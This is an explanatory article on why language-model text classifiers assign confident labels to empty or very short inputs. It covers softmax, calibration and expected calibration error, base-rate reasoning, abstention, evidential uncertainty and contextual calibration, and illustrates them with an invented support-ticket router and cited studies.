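# Overconfident classification by language models on very short or empty inputs

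## How language models classify text and report confidence

Text classification sorts text into categories from a fixed list, such as support tickets by department, product reviews by sentiment, or survey answers by theme. Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues, now do much of this work. Most systems can also return a confidence score, which estimates how likely the chosen category is to be correct. Some inputs contain little or no text, and language models often assign these a category too, with a high confidence score.

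In a hypothetical example, a company uses a language model to route support tickets to its Billing, Technical or Account department. A customer presses "send" before typing anything, and the router returns "Billing, 0.91" for the empty message. No employee could have told from the message where it belonged, but the ticket is now labeled the same way as a complaint about an invoice. How the company built the router determines what the 0.91 means and why it is so high.

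### Three constructions

One way to build a classifier is to fine-tune a language model. Developers take a model already trained on general text, often a small one such as Google's BERT, and add a final layer with one output for each label. They then train it on texts that people have labelled, until the layer gives the correct label the highest score. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) cites evidence that small models of this kind often still beat much larger prompted ones. This approach requires labelled data and a new round of training each time the label set changes.

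A prompted model needs no such training. The developer writes the task into a prompt, which contains instructions, the label set and the text, and can then get a label out by scoring. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Software can read off the probability of each label at the point where the answer belongs and take the highest. Where a label runs to several tokens, the probabilities multiply: the probability of "very positive" is that of "very", times that of "positive" once "very" stands before it. Cook and Song write this as a sum of logarithms,

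$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the label $y$. Long labels collect more factors below one and so tend to score lower, which is why some systems adjust for length or swap the labels for single letters. The letters save computing time, but in Cook and Song's tests they cost three to six points of accuracy on average.

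In the remaining construction, the prompted model writes a short reply, and ordinary code searches the reply for the name of a label. Many developers have no alternative, because scoring requires token probabilities and some commercial services do not return them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among these services.

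Scoring labels and writing them give almost the same accuracy, but they differ in confidence. Cook and Song ran eleven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. Averaged over nine of the models, excluding two small Llama models, accuracy was 0.724 with written labels and 0.723 with scored ones.

### How softmax produces a probability

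The last layer of a fine-tuned classifier produces raw scores, or logits, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total over all $K$ labels:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the router gives the empty ticket a score of 4 for Billing, 1 for Technical and 1 for Account. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ is about 2.7, the three exponentials total about 60. Softmax divides each exponential by this total, so the probabilities always sum to one. Here they are about 0.91 for Billing and 0.045 for each of the other two.

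Subtracting ten from every score gives −6, −9 and −9 but leaves the probabilities exactly the same, because the factor $e^{-10}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Softmax keeps only the differences between scores. If a text that resembles none of the categories received low scores for all of them, that information would be lost at this step. Training is also insensitive to the overall level of the scores. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020), which concerns image classifiers, describes how training with softmax raises the correct class's score relative to the others, whose scores need not fall by much.

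The probabilities must sum to one over the label set, so the classifier cannot assign any to "none of these". A three-label classifier comes closest when it gives each label 0.33, but a ticket about both an invoice and a broken login can produce a similar spread. Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, removed the constraint by replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid function for each label, which maps that label's score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Their classifier rejected a document when every value fell below its label's threshold. Trained on five of twenty newsgroup topics and tested on all twenty, it reached 82.3 on a 100-point measure that averages performance over the known topics and the rejected class, compared with 35.7 for OpenMax, an earlier method that adds rejection to a softmax-trained network. The documents to reject were posts on unfamiliar topics,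 so the result shows that separate scores leave room for rejection but gives little evidence of how they would treat empty input.

Scoring only the labels with a prompted model discards information in a similar way. Suppose that after the prompt with the empty ticket, the model gives "Billing" a probability of 0.010 and the other two labels 0.0005 each. The remaining 98.9% is on tokens that would start a different reply, perhaps one pointing out that the message is blank. Applying softmax to the three log-probabilities divides each probability by their sum, 0.011, so Billing again comes out at 0.91. These figures are invented, but Cook and Song describe how software that restricts output to a fixed list of labels can force a choice among tokens that are all extremely unlikely.

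### Output probability and stated confidence

The confidence figures described so far are output probabilities, which software computes from the numbers inside the model. A label the model writes as text doesn't come with a probability, so developers commonly use the prompt to ask for a confidence figure. The model writes this figure, called stated confidence, after its label (for example, "95%") in the same way as it writes any other text. The two kinds of figure look alike in a log file because both are numbers between 0 and 1.

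A model's stated confidence can differ widely from the probability it assigns to its answer when generating tokens. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical multiple-choice questions in which an "insufficient information" option replaced the correct answer. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, stated an average confidence of 0.970, but its average output probability for the same choices was 0.280, barely above the 0.25 that an even spread over four options would give. The two averages nearly agreed for OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 0.863 stated and 0.883 from the tokens. The comparison was impossible for GPT-5 because OpenAI's service did not supply the token probabilities.

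Stated confidence is also coarse. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to classify film-review sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset, and to state its confidence each time. It used only eight values across the dataset, none of them 0.91, and more than half of its answers carried exactly 95%. With so few values, there are few possible thresholds for setting aside doubtful cases. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of predictions left an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next available threshold, the first to give an accuracy above 98%, meant setting aside 39.7%.

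Researchers only partly understand how a model produces its stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemma, measured the model's internal activity just after it had written its answer. That activity accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what six summaries of the token probabilities could explain. The stated confidence therefore contains some information that those summaries do not, but that information may not be accurate.

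Output probability also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and varied only the text before each answer. The average token score of the answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced them. In the original prompt, the average score exceeded accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but after the bare question it fell below accuracy in 18. The wording of the instruction accounted for most of the shift in how token scores compared with stated confidence. Free-text answers compete with many other phrasings, so the effect is probably smaller for a short label set, but a classifier's output probability still depends on the prompt as well as the text.

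### Calibration and overconfidence

Either kind of figure is useful to the extent that it matches how often the classifier is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard definition: a classifier is calibrated when, at every level of confidence, the share of its labels that turn out right equals that confidence. With $\hat{y}$ for the chosen label, $y$ for the correct one and $c$ for the confidence,

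$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the labels it gives at 80% confidence should be right. It is overconfident on a kind of input if its confidence is higher than its accuracy on inputs of that kind. Calibration is separate from accuracy and describes a set of predictions, not a single one. For example, a classifier that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

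The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected calibration error of zero. The measured error depends on how one groups predictions into confidence bins, and a classifier can approach zero just by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence for every input.

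That weakness matters for near-empty inputs. Suppose the invented router handles 1,000 tickets, all at a confidence of 0.91. It correctly labels 912 of the 950 tickets that contain a message. The other 50 are blank, and any department counts as wrong for a blank ticket. Overall accuracy is 91.2% and the ECE is 0.002, so the router looks almost perfectly calibrated, but on the blank tickets alone the ECE is 0.91. A classifier can therefore have a good overall ECE while failing completely on a small class of inputs, and only measuring that class separately will reveal the failure.

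Another measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A method can have a better ECE than another but a worse AUROC. In Cook and Song's comparison, confidence stated after the label on a five-step verbal scale had an average ECE of 0.150 and an AUROC of 0.636. Scoring by total label probability had a worse ECE, 0.223, and a better AUROC, 0.764. AUROC matters more for deciding which tickets a person should look at, since a developer can rescale the confidence scores afterwards if they already rank answers well.

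Developers will seldom find either figure published. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They also note that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks before they are trained as assistants, and that this training makes calibration worse even where it improves accuracy.

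### Kinds of near-empty input

Near-empty inputs come in several kinds, most of which arise from ordinary faults in software or ordinary behaviour by users.

| Kind | Example | A common origin |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | no characters at all | A failed upload, where text extraction returns nothing; a skipped survey box |
| White space | spaces or line breaks | An e-mail that held only an image, after conversion to plain text strips the formatting |
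| Punctuation alone | "...", "-" | A respondent getting past a compulsory box; stray marks from a scanned page |
| Placeholder | "N/A", "null" | Software that writes a missing value as a word |
| Single word | "ok", "yes" | A chat turn that reaches the classifier without the question before it |
| Fragment | "I was trying to" | A message sent too early, or cut off by a length limit |

Survey researchers have studied the problem longest. *A Semi-Automated Nonresponse Detection for Surveys (SANDS) model for open-response data* (Cibelli Hibben, Smith and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier estimates that 10–20% of responses to open-ended questions are non-answers. Its categories for the US National Center for Health Statistics include blank responses, gibberish ("dfgjh"), "DK" for "don't know", and refusals such as "no comment".

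Length alone does not identify near-empty inputs. In a pandemic survey, an older rule-based tool flagged "furloughed" and "quarantine" as non-answers because each was a single word, though both were valid answers. It also accepted the six-word non-answer "this is not a good question". When the survey asked what people had been thinking about when they reported on social distancing, human reviewers accepted "Courtesy" and rejected "Money". A one-word answer is near-empty only if it leaves the label undetermined, which depends on the question. The reviewers agreed with one another less often about this boundary than about gibberish or refusals.

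### What the model receives when the text is empty

A classifier receives input even when the text is empty. A BERT-style classifier, for example, receives the special tokens that mark the start and end of every text, and its classification layer computes scores from them. Shu and colleagues cut or padded each document to 2,000 words, so a blank one would have entered their network as 2,000 units of padding.

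A chat model receives template text even when the user's query is empty. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's input as an opening template, the user's query and a closing template. In Llama-3, the opening template consists of special tokens that announce a user's turn, and the closing template ends that turn and opens the assistant's. Xu and colleagues found that Llama-3-Instruct wrote a plausible user request when given only the opening template, and they collected 4 million requests with responses by repeating this. A classifier's input also includes the closing template, so the model replies instead of inventing the text to be classified, but it replies from a context that normally contains a real request.

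When a query is empty, the model has only the developer's prompt to work from. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide for customers who build such systems, includes a complete example of a prompt in which a function inserts the ticket between two request tags. If the ticket is empty, there is nothing between the tags, but the rest of the prompt is unchanged. It still instructs the model to act as a ticket classification system and identify the customer's core intent. It also lists three valid intents and states that a request may have "ONLY ONE applicable intent". The prompt still contains worked examples, and the three that the guide prints in full are all labeled "Support, Feedback, Complaint".

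The same function converts any value it receives into text when it builds the prompt, so if the ticket system passes Python's marker for "no value", the word "None" appears between the tags. Anthropic's list of difficult cases to prepare for covers indirect requests, strong emotion and tickets with several issues, but not blank tickets.

The software then handles the ticket like any other, either scoring the labels or searching the model's reply for one. Anything that pushes the result towards Billing must come from the instructions, the label names, the examples and the patterns the model learned in training. Together these produce the model's label bias, a preference among labels that does not depend on the text.

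## What a classifier should say about a text with no evidence in it

Label bias is a departure from the correct output, so measuring it requires knowing the correct output for a blank text. There are three main candidates. The classifier could give every label the same probability, report the base rates (how often each label is correct across everything it receives), or abstain by returning no substantive label.

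### The case for each answer

Equal probability is an appealing answer because a blank text gives no reason to prefer one label to another. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) relied on this idea in *Calibrate Before Use*, when they showed GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, one negative and one positive film review and then asked it to classify the string "N/A". They wrote that the model would ideally score the string 50% Positive and 50% Negative, but it scored it 61.8% Positive. They attributed the excess to the prompt and the model, since "N/A" favors neither label. Equal probability therefore provides a baseline for measuring label bias without data about the people who write the texts.

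However, the film-review dataset in that study has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so equal probabilities match the base rates there. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) points out that methods that correct models towards equal probabilities typically assume all labels are equally common. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that divides out a model's label preferences, and notes that this correction lowers accuracy when some labels are far more common than others.

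The case for base rates begins with the fact that an experienced employee would use them. After a year on the ticket queue, an employee who has to guess where a blank ticket belongs will name the department that gets the most tickets. If blank tickets are divided among departments in the same proportions as other tickets, no other guess is right more often.

A classifier can avoid guessing a label for a text with no evidence in it by abstaining. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) treats abstention as a third output beside the two labels, a "don't know" that carries a smaller penalty than a mistake. If a ticket router sends a blank ticket to Billing, it wastes a clerk's time and delays the customer, while an automatic request to resend the message takes almost no effort. Developers can also train a classifier to abstain by adding "abstention" to the label set and giving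 it examples. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) cautions that labeling training data this way is often not useful, but blank texts are an easier case because developers can produce as many as they need.

A classifier can abstain with either set of probabilities, because abstaining is a decision about what to do with an estimate of what is likely. For example, a router can estimate a 60% chance that a blank ticket concerns billing and still withhold the label. The rule for when to withhold a label is a separate question, and the probabilities need to be justified first.

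### The base-rate argument

The argument for base rates has four premises:

1. Every ticket has exactly one correct label, even if its text is blank.
2. Before anyone reads a ticket, the probability of each label is its base rate. This is the prior.
3. Blank texts are equally common under every label, so a blank text carries no evidence about which label is correct.
4. The probability after reading the text, called the posterior, follows from Bayes's rule.

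With $x$ for the text and $y$ for a label, Bayes's rule is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P(y')}.$$

If blank texts are equally common under every label, $P(x \mid y)$ is the same for every $y$ and cancels out of Bayes' rule. The posterior $P(y \mid x)$ therefore equals the prior $P(y)$.

High confidence on a blank text can be correct. If 95% of a company's tickets concern billing, and the same is true of its blank tickets, then "Billing, 0.95" is the right output for a blank ticket because the label will be correct 95% of the time. An auditor who counts every confident label on a blank text as an error would misjudge this classifier.

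The argument justifies reporting a particular number, the base rate, but a classifier needs a way to arrive at it. A fine-tuned classifier can learn the base rates if its training data has the same mix of labels as the live queue. Developers often train on equal numbers of each label to help the classifier with rare ones, and it then learns a different mix. A prompted model has no access to a company's base rates unless the prompt includes them. If a model without those figures returns "Billing, 0.91" for an empty ticket and 91% of tickets concern billing, the match is a coincidence, and it could disappear when someone rewords the prompt.

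### Blankness as evidence

Blank texts are often more common under some labels than others, because whatever led a person or program to leave the text blank may be related to the label. Suppose a router sorts messages into Billing, Technical and Complaint, with base rates of 60%, 30% and 10%. Blank messages make up 5% of Technical messages and 1% of each of the others, perhaps because the fault a customer wants to report also breaks the contact form.

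| Label | Messages per 1,000 | Share that are blank | Blank messages | Posterior for a blank message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 600 | 1% | 6 | 27% |
| Technical | 300 | 5% | 15 | 68% |
| Complaint | 100 | 1% | 1 | 5% |

Of the 22 blank messages in every thousand, 15 are technical. A classifier that reported the base rates would label all 22 Billing with 60% confidence and be right 27% of the time. Equal probabilities would also be wrong. The correct posterior comes from the same formula as before, using the actual blank rates. The company can't get those rates from the blank messages themselves, so it has to contact the senders and find out what they wanted.

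Real data show the same effect, though it can be small. In *Application of latent semantic analysis for open-ended responses*, Leleu, Jacobson and colleagues (2011) studied a health survey of US military personnel that ended by asking whether they had any other health concerns. In the first group of 77,042 participants, 14,692 wrote something meaningful. The rest left the box empty or entered something like "No" or "N/A". Of the whole group, 7.7% described their health as fair or poor, compared with 13.3% of those who wrote a meaningful answer. These figures imply about 6.4% for the rest.

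Bayes's rule gives the same result. About 67% of people in fair or poor health left no meaningful comment, compared with 81% of the whole group, so an empty box lowers the probability of fair or poor health from the base rate of 7.7% to about 6.4% (7.7% × 67/81). An empty box is therefore weak evidence of better health, and a classifier that ignored it and reported the base rate would have been nearly right in this survey.

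Medical records provide stronger cases. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of a patient whose record has no cholesterol measurement, probably because the doctor considered the patient's risk too low to order one. The missing value then suggests a better prognosis. *Preserving Informative Presence* reports a direct test with a model that used five vital signs and age to predict when hospital patients would deteriorate. Adding a yes-or-no marker for whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised the model's AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849.

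The records in these examples contain other information, and a text classifier may have less. But the kind of blank can itself be informative. If a company's mobile app is the only source that writes "null" for a missing message, then a "null" message came from the app, and app users may have different problems from people who write by e-mail.

### Texts that no label fits

A stronger objection is that some texts have no correct label. If a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, neither label is correct for a blank review, because it expresses no opinion. Giving each label a probability of 0.5 would wrongly imply that one of them is correct but unknown. Using the labels' base rates as the probabilities would imply the same thing.

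In 1950 P. F. Strawson argued that a sentence about the present king of France is neither true nor false, because it presupposes a king who does not exist. *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* quotes him as saying that the question of its truth "simply doesn't arise". Similarly, asking which opinion a review expresses presupposes that it expresses one.

Classifiers have a presupposition of this kind built in. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls it the closed set assumption: a model trained on cats and dogs implicitly assumes that nothing else exists. *Latent Cognizance* (2021) makes the assumption explicit by interpreting a softmax output as a conditional probability. Let $s$ stand for "this input belongs to one of the known classes". The classifier's output for class $k$ is then $p(y = k \mid x, s)$, and the probability that the input really belongs to class $k$ is

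$$p(y = k, s \mid x) = p(y = k \mid x, s)\; p(s \mid x).$$

Suppose a classifier outputs 0.91 Positive for a blank review, and the chance that a blank review expresses any opinion is 2%. If 0.91 is the probability that the review is positive given that it expresses an opinion, then the overall probability that it is positive is 0.91 × 0.02, or about 0.018. The 0.91 may be correct in that conditional sense, but few people who read the log will take it that way.

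The objection applies to labels that describe the text, such as "positive", because a blank text has no tone. It usually doesn't apply to the ticket router, whose labels, such as "technical", describe what the customer needs. A customer who pressed "send" too early still needs something, so there is a correct label to be uncertain about, and the Bayesian calculation makes sense. The exceptions are blank tickets with no customer behind them, such as those a monitoring script creates, which belong to no department.

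*Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of rejection, another name for abstention. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs whose class is unclear, and outlier rejection is for inputs outside all the known classes. A blank ticket from a real customer calls for ambiguity rejection because more information would settle where it should go, while a blank review calls for outlier rejection because it has no opinion to classify. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of questions that models should decline to answer, similarly separates questions that lack necessary details from questions that rest on a false premise.

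In language identification, it is easy to see when a text has no true label. The classifier in *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier* (2021) abstains on a text of only digits, because such a text isn't in any language. In one of the paper's tests, on passages from Wikipedia, the language of the source edition counted as the correct answer, even for a string that could have come from several editions. Every abstention counted as an error, so a classifier that guessed could score higher than one that correctly abstained.

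### "Equally likely" and "unknown"

Where a correct label exists but nobody knows the base rates, using equal probabilities to express ignorance makes the result depend on how the options are described. The principle of indifference, as stated in Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), is that we should believe several outcomes equally if we have no grounds for preferring any of them. Norton repeats a problem raised by the economist John Maynard Keynes. If we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, the principle gives France a probability of 1/3. If we describe the same options as France and the British Isles, it gives France 1/2, although we have learned nothing more about the man.

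The same thing happens to a ticket router. If it treats three departments as equally likely, it gives Billing a probability of 1/3 on a blank ticket. If the company then merges Technical and Complaint into an "Other" queue, Billing rises to 1/2, although the customers haven't changed. Merging doesn't affect Billing if the router uses base rates, because the 30% and 10% shares of the merged queues add up to 40% and Billing stays at 60%.

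Some philosophers reply that the principle applies to only one of the competing descriptions. Norton finds it far-fetched that any description could have that special status. A router has an official label set, but it reflects how the company organizes its staff and is no guide to what customers want. Norton concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. A completely ignorant person believes "Ireland" and "Ireland or Great Britain" to the same degree, but additive probabilities allow this only if "Great Britain" has probability zero.

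The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses two coins to show that a single probability leaves out how much evidence supports it. One coin is known to be fair, and about half of its hundred recorded tosses have landed heads. The other has an unknown bias and no recorded tosses. The probability of heads seems to be one half for both, but only the fair coin's figure is based on evidence. Philosophers distinguish the weight of evidence, which is how much there is, from its balance, which is the direction it points. One way to represent the difference between the coins is to describe a belief by a set of probabilities, which contains only 0.5 for the fair coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the unknown one.

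A text can contain no evidence even when the classifier, or its owner, has plenty from elsewhere. A company that has followed up thousands of blank tickets and found that 68% were technical is in a similar position to someone who knows the coin's odds, because it knows a lot about blank tickets in general even though it knows nothing about the particular one. A company that has just started using its router has no such record, and any figure the router gives for a blank ticket resembles a guess about the coin whose odds are unknown.

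Defenders of single probabilities reply that an even spread already is suspended judgment, since it is the least committal distribution available. They also reply that the weight of evidence behind a probability shows in how easily new evidence changes it. Adding the word "invoice" should change the estimate a lot for a blank ticket and much less for a long ticket that already mentions several problems. The second reply is correct, but it doesn't help the person reading the router's log, because the log holds one set of probabilities per ticket and no record of how new evidence would have changed them.

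Some classifiers output the weight of evidence as a separate number. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced softmax with a layer that produces an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of the $K$ labels. Belief in each label, $b_k$, and overall uncertainty, $u$, are then

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{K} (e_i + 1).$$

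The beliefs and the uncertainty sum to one. With no evidence for any label, $S$ equals $K$, every belief is zero and the uncertainty is 1, which explicitly represents not knowing the label. The classifier can still give each label an ordinary probability, $(e_k + 1)/S$.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) gives a three-label example of what the uncertainty value adds. With 49 units of evidence for each label, the probabilities are 1/3 each and the uncertainty is 3/150, or 0.02. With no evidence, the probabilities are still 1/3 each, but the uncertainty is 1. The evidential output can therefore distinguish a blank ticket from one about both an invoice and a broken login, which softmax may score alike. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) applies the same distinction to text, using lack of evidence to tell inputs unlike the training data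 from inputs on the border between two categories.

It is less clear whether a trained network's evidence figures can be trusted. Sensoy and colleagues had to add a training penalty that pushes the evidence towards zero for examples the network gets wrong, and they tested their method on images. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes from theory and experiments that these methods do not faithfully represent epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The equations describe a better form of output than a single set of probabilities, but a network that uses this form can still assign strong evidence to Billing on an empty ticket.

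### Short texts and uninformative texts

Under Bayes's rule, a text is uninformative for a label set if it is equally probable under every label, because reading it then leaves the prior unchanged. This does not depend on length. A 200-word legal disclaimer that a mail program adds to every message is uninformative. The single word "refund" is strong evidence for routing a support ticket.

The pandemic survey described earlier showed that length is a poor substitute, and a trained model can make similar mistakes. In *Toward a semi-automated item nonresponse detector model for open-response data*, Cibelli Hibben, Smith and colleagues (2022) asked people why religion was or wasn't important to them and used a fine-tuned model to find non-answers. Human reviewers judged 952 of the 1,250 replies it flagged to be valid, including the single word "Faith".

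Whether a short text is informative depends on the label set and on what came before it:

| Text | A task where it settles the label | A task where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | Is this product review positive or negative? | Which department should handle this ticket? |
| "no" | Did our answer solve the customer's problem? | What is the patient worried about? |
| "help" | Does this chatbot user want assistance? | Which department should handle this ticket? |
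| "fire" | Which emergency service does the sender need? | Is this social media post praise or a warning? |
| A lone thumbs-up emoji | Did the guest accept the invitation? | What language is this message in? |
| "N/A" | Did the respondent give a reason? | Which reason did the respondent give? |
| "B" | Is this multiple-choice answer correct? | What subject is the student studying? |

Whether a text contains enough evidence for a label depends on the label set. "Terrible" is enough to classify a review as negative, but not to tell whether the reviewer would give one star or two. "Help" is nearly uninformative for a ticket router because customers of every department want help. On an emergency line, it doesn't indicate which service to send either, but someone could die if it goes unanswered, so the right response is to withhold the label and have a person reply at once.

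In the military survey, "No" fully answered the question of whether participants had further health concerns. Leleu and colleagues still removed such replies before sorting the comments by topic, which was reasonable because "No" has no topic. *Artificial Intelligence in Speech–Language Pathology Practice and Education*, a survey of clinicians and students in Saudi Arabia, also excluded "No", "-" and "I don't know" from the analysis of its open questions.

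Some label sets include a category for non-answers, and a classifier should then use that category instead of abstaining. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to sort German survey responses about why people took part in a survey panel. One of the 22 categories was "no reason", which human coders assigned to blank responses, "don't know" and fillers such as "xxx". OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to give any category to more than 60% of the responses that belonged there, even though the prompt told it to make its best guess. Fine-tuning on about 4,000 coded responses nearly eliminated the problem, leaving only four of the 1,024 test responses without a category.

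"N/A" can even provide unintended evidence. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model classifies whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were "N/A", the model was biased towards "yes", apparently because the two strings match.

Sometimes the missing context is audio or visual. *Is This It?* (2024) analyzed 284 remarks people made to a spoken assistant as it guided them through a task. Each remark was a request for help, an acknowledgment, a signal to move to another step, or the person talking to themselves. In 33 cases the speech recognizer returned only "Ok". The transcript often isn't enough to tell which kind of remark an "Ok" was, so the assistant would need to hear the tone of voice or see what the person was doing.

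Context can also change a label that seemed certain. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), annotators from the same pool labeled a set of tweets twice, once with the preceding conversation and once without. They marked 18% as abusive without the conversation and 10% with it. Most of these tweets had enough words to judge, but many annotators chose the wrong label when they saw only the tweet.

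The letter "B" is the extreme case. On its own, it gives no evidence of whether a student is right, but a model that also has the question, the options and the answer key can determine this and should be close to certain. A filter that discarded every text under five characters would discard every one-letter answer in a multiple-choice exam.

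## Label preferences that show when the input is blank

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being a positive review while they were investigating how the model's accuracy depended on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. A 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 classified 88.5% of film reviews correctly when the prompt contained a negative example followed by a positive one, but 51.3%, about as many as guessing would, when the same two examples were in the opposite order.

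### Three sources of label bias

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three preferences that affected GPT-3's answers regardless of the review. The first, majority-label bias, favors labels that appear often among the examples in the prompt. The second, recency bias, favors labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the majority. With three positive examples followed by one negative, GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although only half were. Recency bias probably also explains the drop to 51.3%, since the prompt that performed badly ended with the negative example.

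Common-token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the text a model learned from. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries divided equally among 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". GPT-3 tended to choose a label more often when its name was more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67). If a ticket router has the same bias, renaming the "Billing" department "Remittances" could change where blank tickets go.

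### Dividing out the preference

If a model's preference among labels is roughly the same for every text, a developer can measure it once and remove it. Zhao and colleagues called their method for doing this contextual calibration. They used "calibration" in the sense of zeroing a scale before use, and noted that this differs from matching a model's confidence to its accuracy.

The method makes sense if the model's probability for a label $y$ combines two factors: its preference for the label, $b(y)$, and the evidence for the label in the text, $e(x,y)$. Rescaled to sum to one, the probabilities are

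$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{b(y)\,e(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} b(y')\,e(x,y')}.$$

This has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the preference in place of the prior. For a content-free input $x_0$, the evidence is the same for every label and cancels, so $p(y \mid x_0)$ is proportional to $b(y)$. Dividing the first probability by the second therefore removes the preference and leaves the evidence:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,/\,p(y \mid x_0)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,/\,p(y' \mid x_0)}.$$

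Suppose that GPT-3, with the prompt that gave "N/A" its 61.8%, scores a lukewarm review 0.58 Positive and 0.42 Negative.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Score for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| First score divided by second | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The label changes from Positive to Negative because the model scored the review as more likely positive than negative, but less likely positive than a text with no content. When there are two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the cutoff for Positive from 0.5 to 0.618. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 scored so many reviews as positive that the best cutoff was 0.68, which would have given 94% accuracy.

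The method needs no labeled data and only a few extra queries per prompt. Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores for three inputs: "N/A", the empty string and the marker that BERT-style models use for a hidden word. With no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. Zhao and colleagues report gains of up to 30.0 points, but their results include a larger one, from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. The method helped least where GPT-3 was already accurate. With eight examples in the prompt, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.6% to 95.3%.

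### Labels of several tokens

The original method scores each label by its first token, so "very positive" and "very negative" get the same score. The obvious extension divides the whole label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) tested this on eight datasets with between 4 and 150 labels, using macro-F1, a 100-point measure of accuracy that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The extended correction lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from 54.2 to 15.4.

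Dividing by a label's blank-input probability magnifies accidental changes in long labels, because their probabilities are extremely small. Suppose a blank ticket gives "Billing" a probability of 0.2 and the three-token label "Account access problem" a probability of 0.00001. With a ticket about an invoice, Billing rises to 0.6, and some incidental wording raises the longer label to 0.00005. After the division, Billing scores 3 and the longer label scores 5, so the classifier chooses the longer label.

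Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense fix this by taking the $n$th root of the probability of a label with $n$ tokens, which gives the geometric average probability per token. They do this for both the text and the content-free input before dividing. In the invented example, the longer label's fivefold increase shrinks to a factor of about 1.7, the cube root of five, so Billing gets the highest score.

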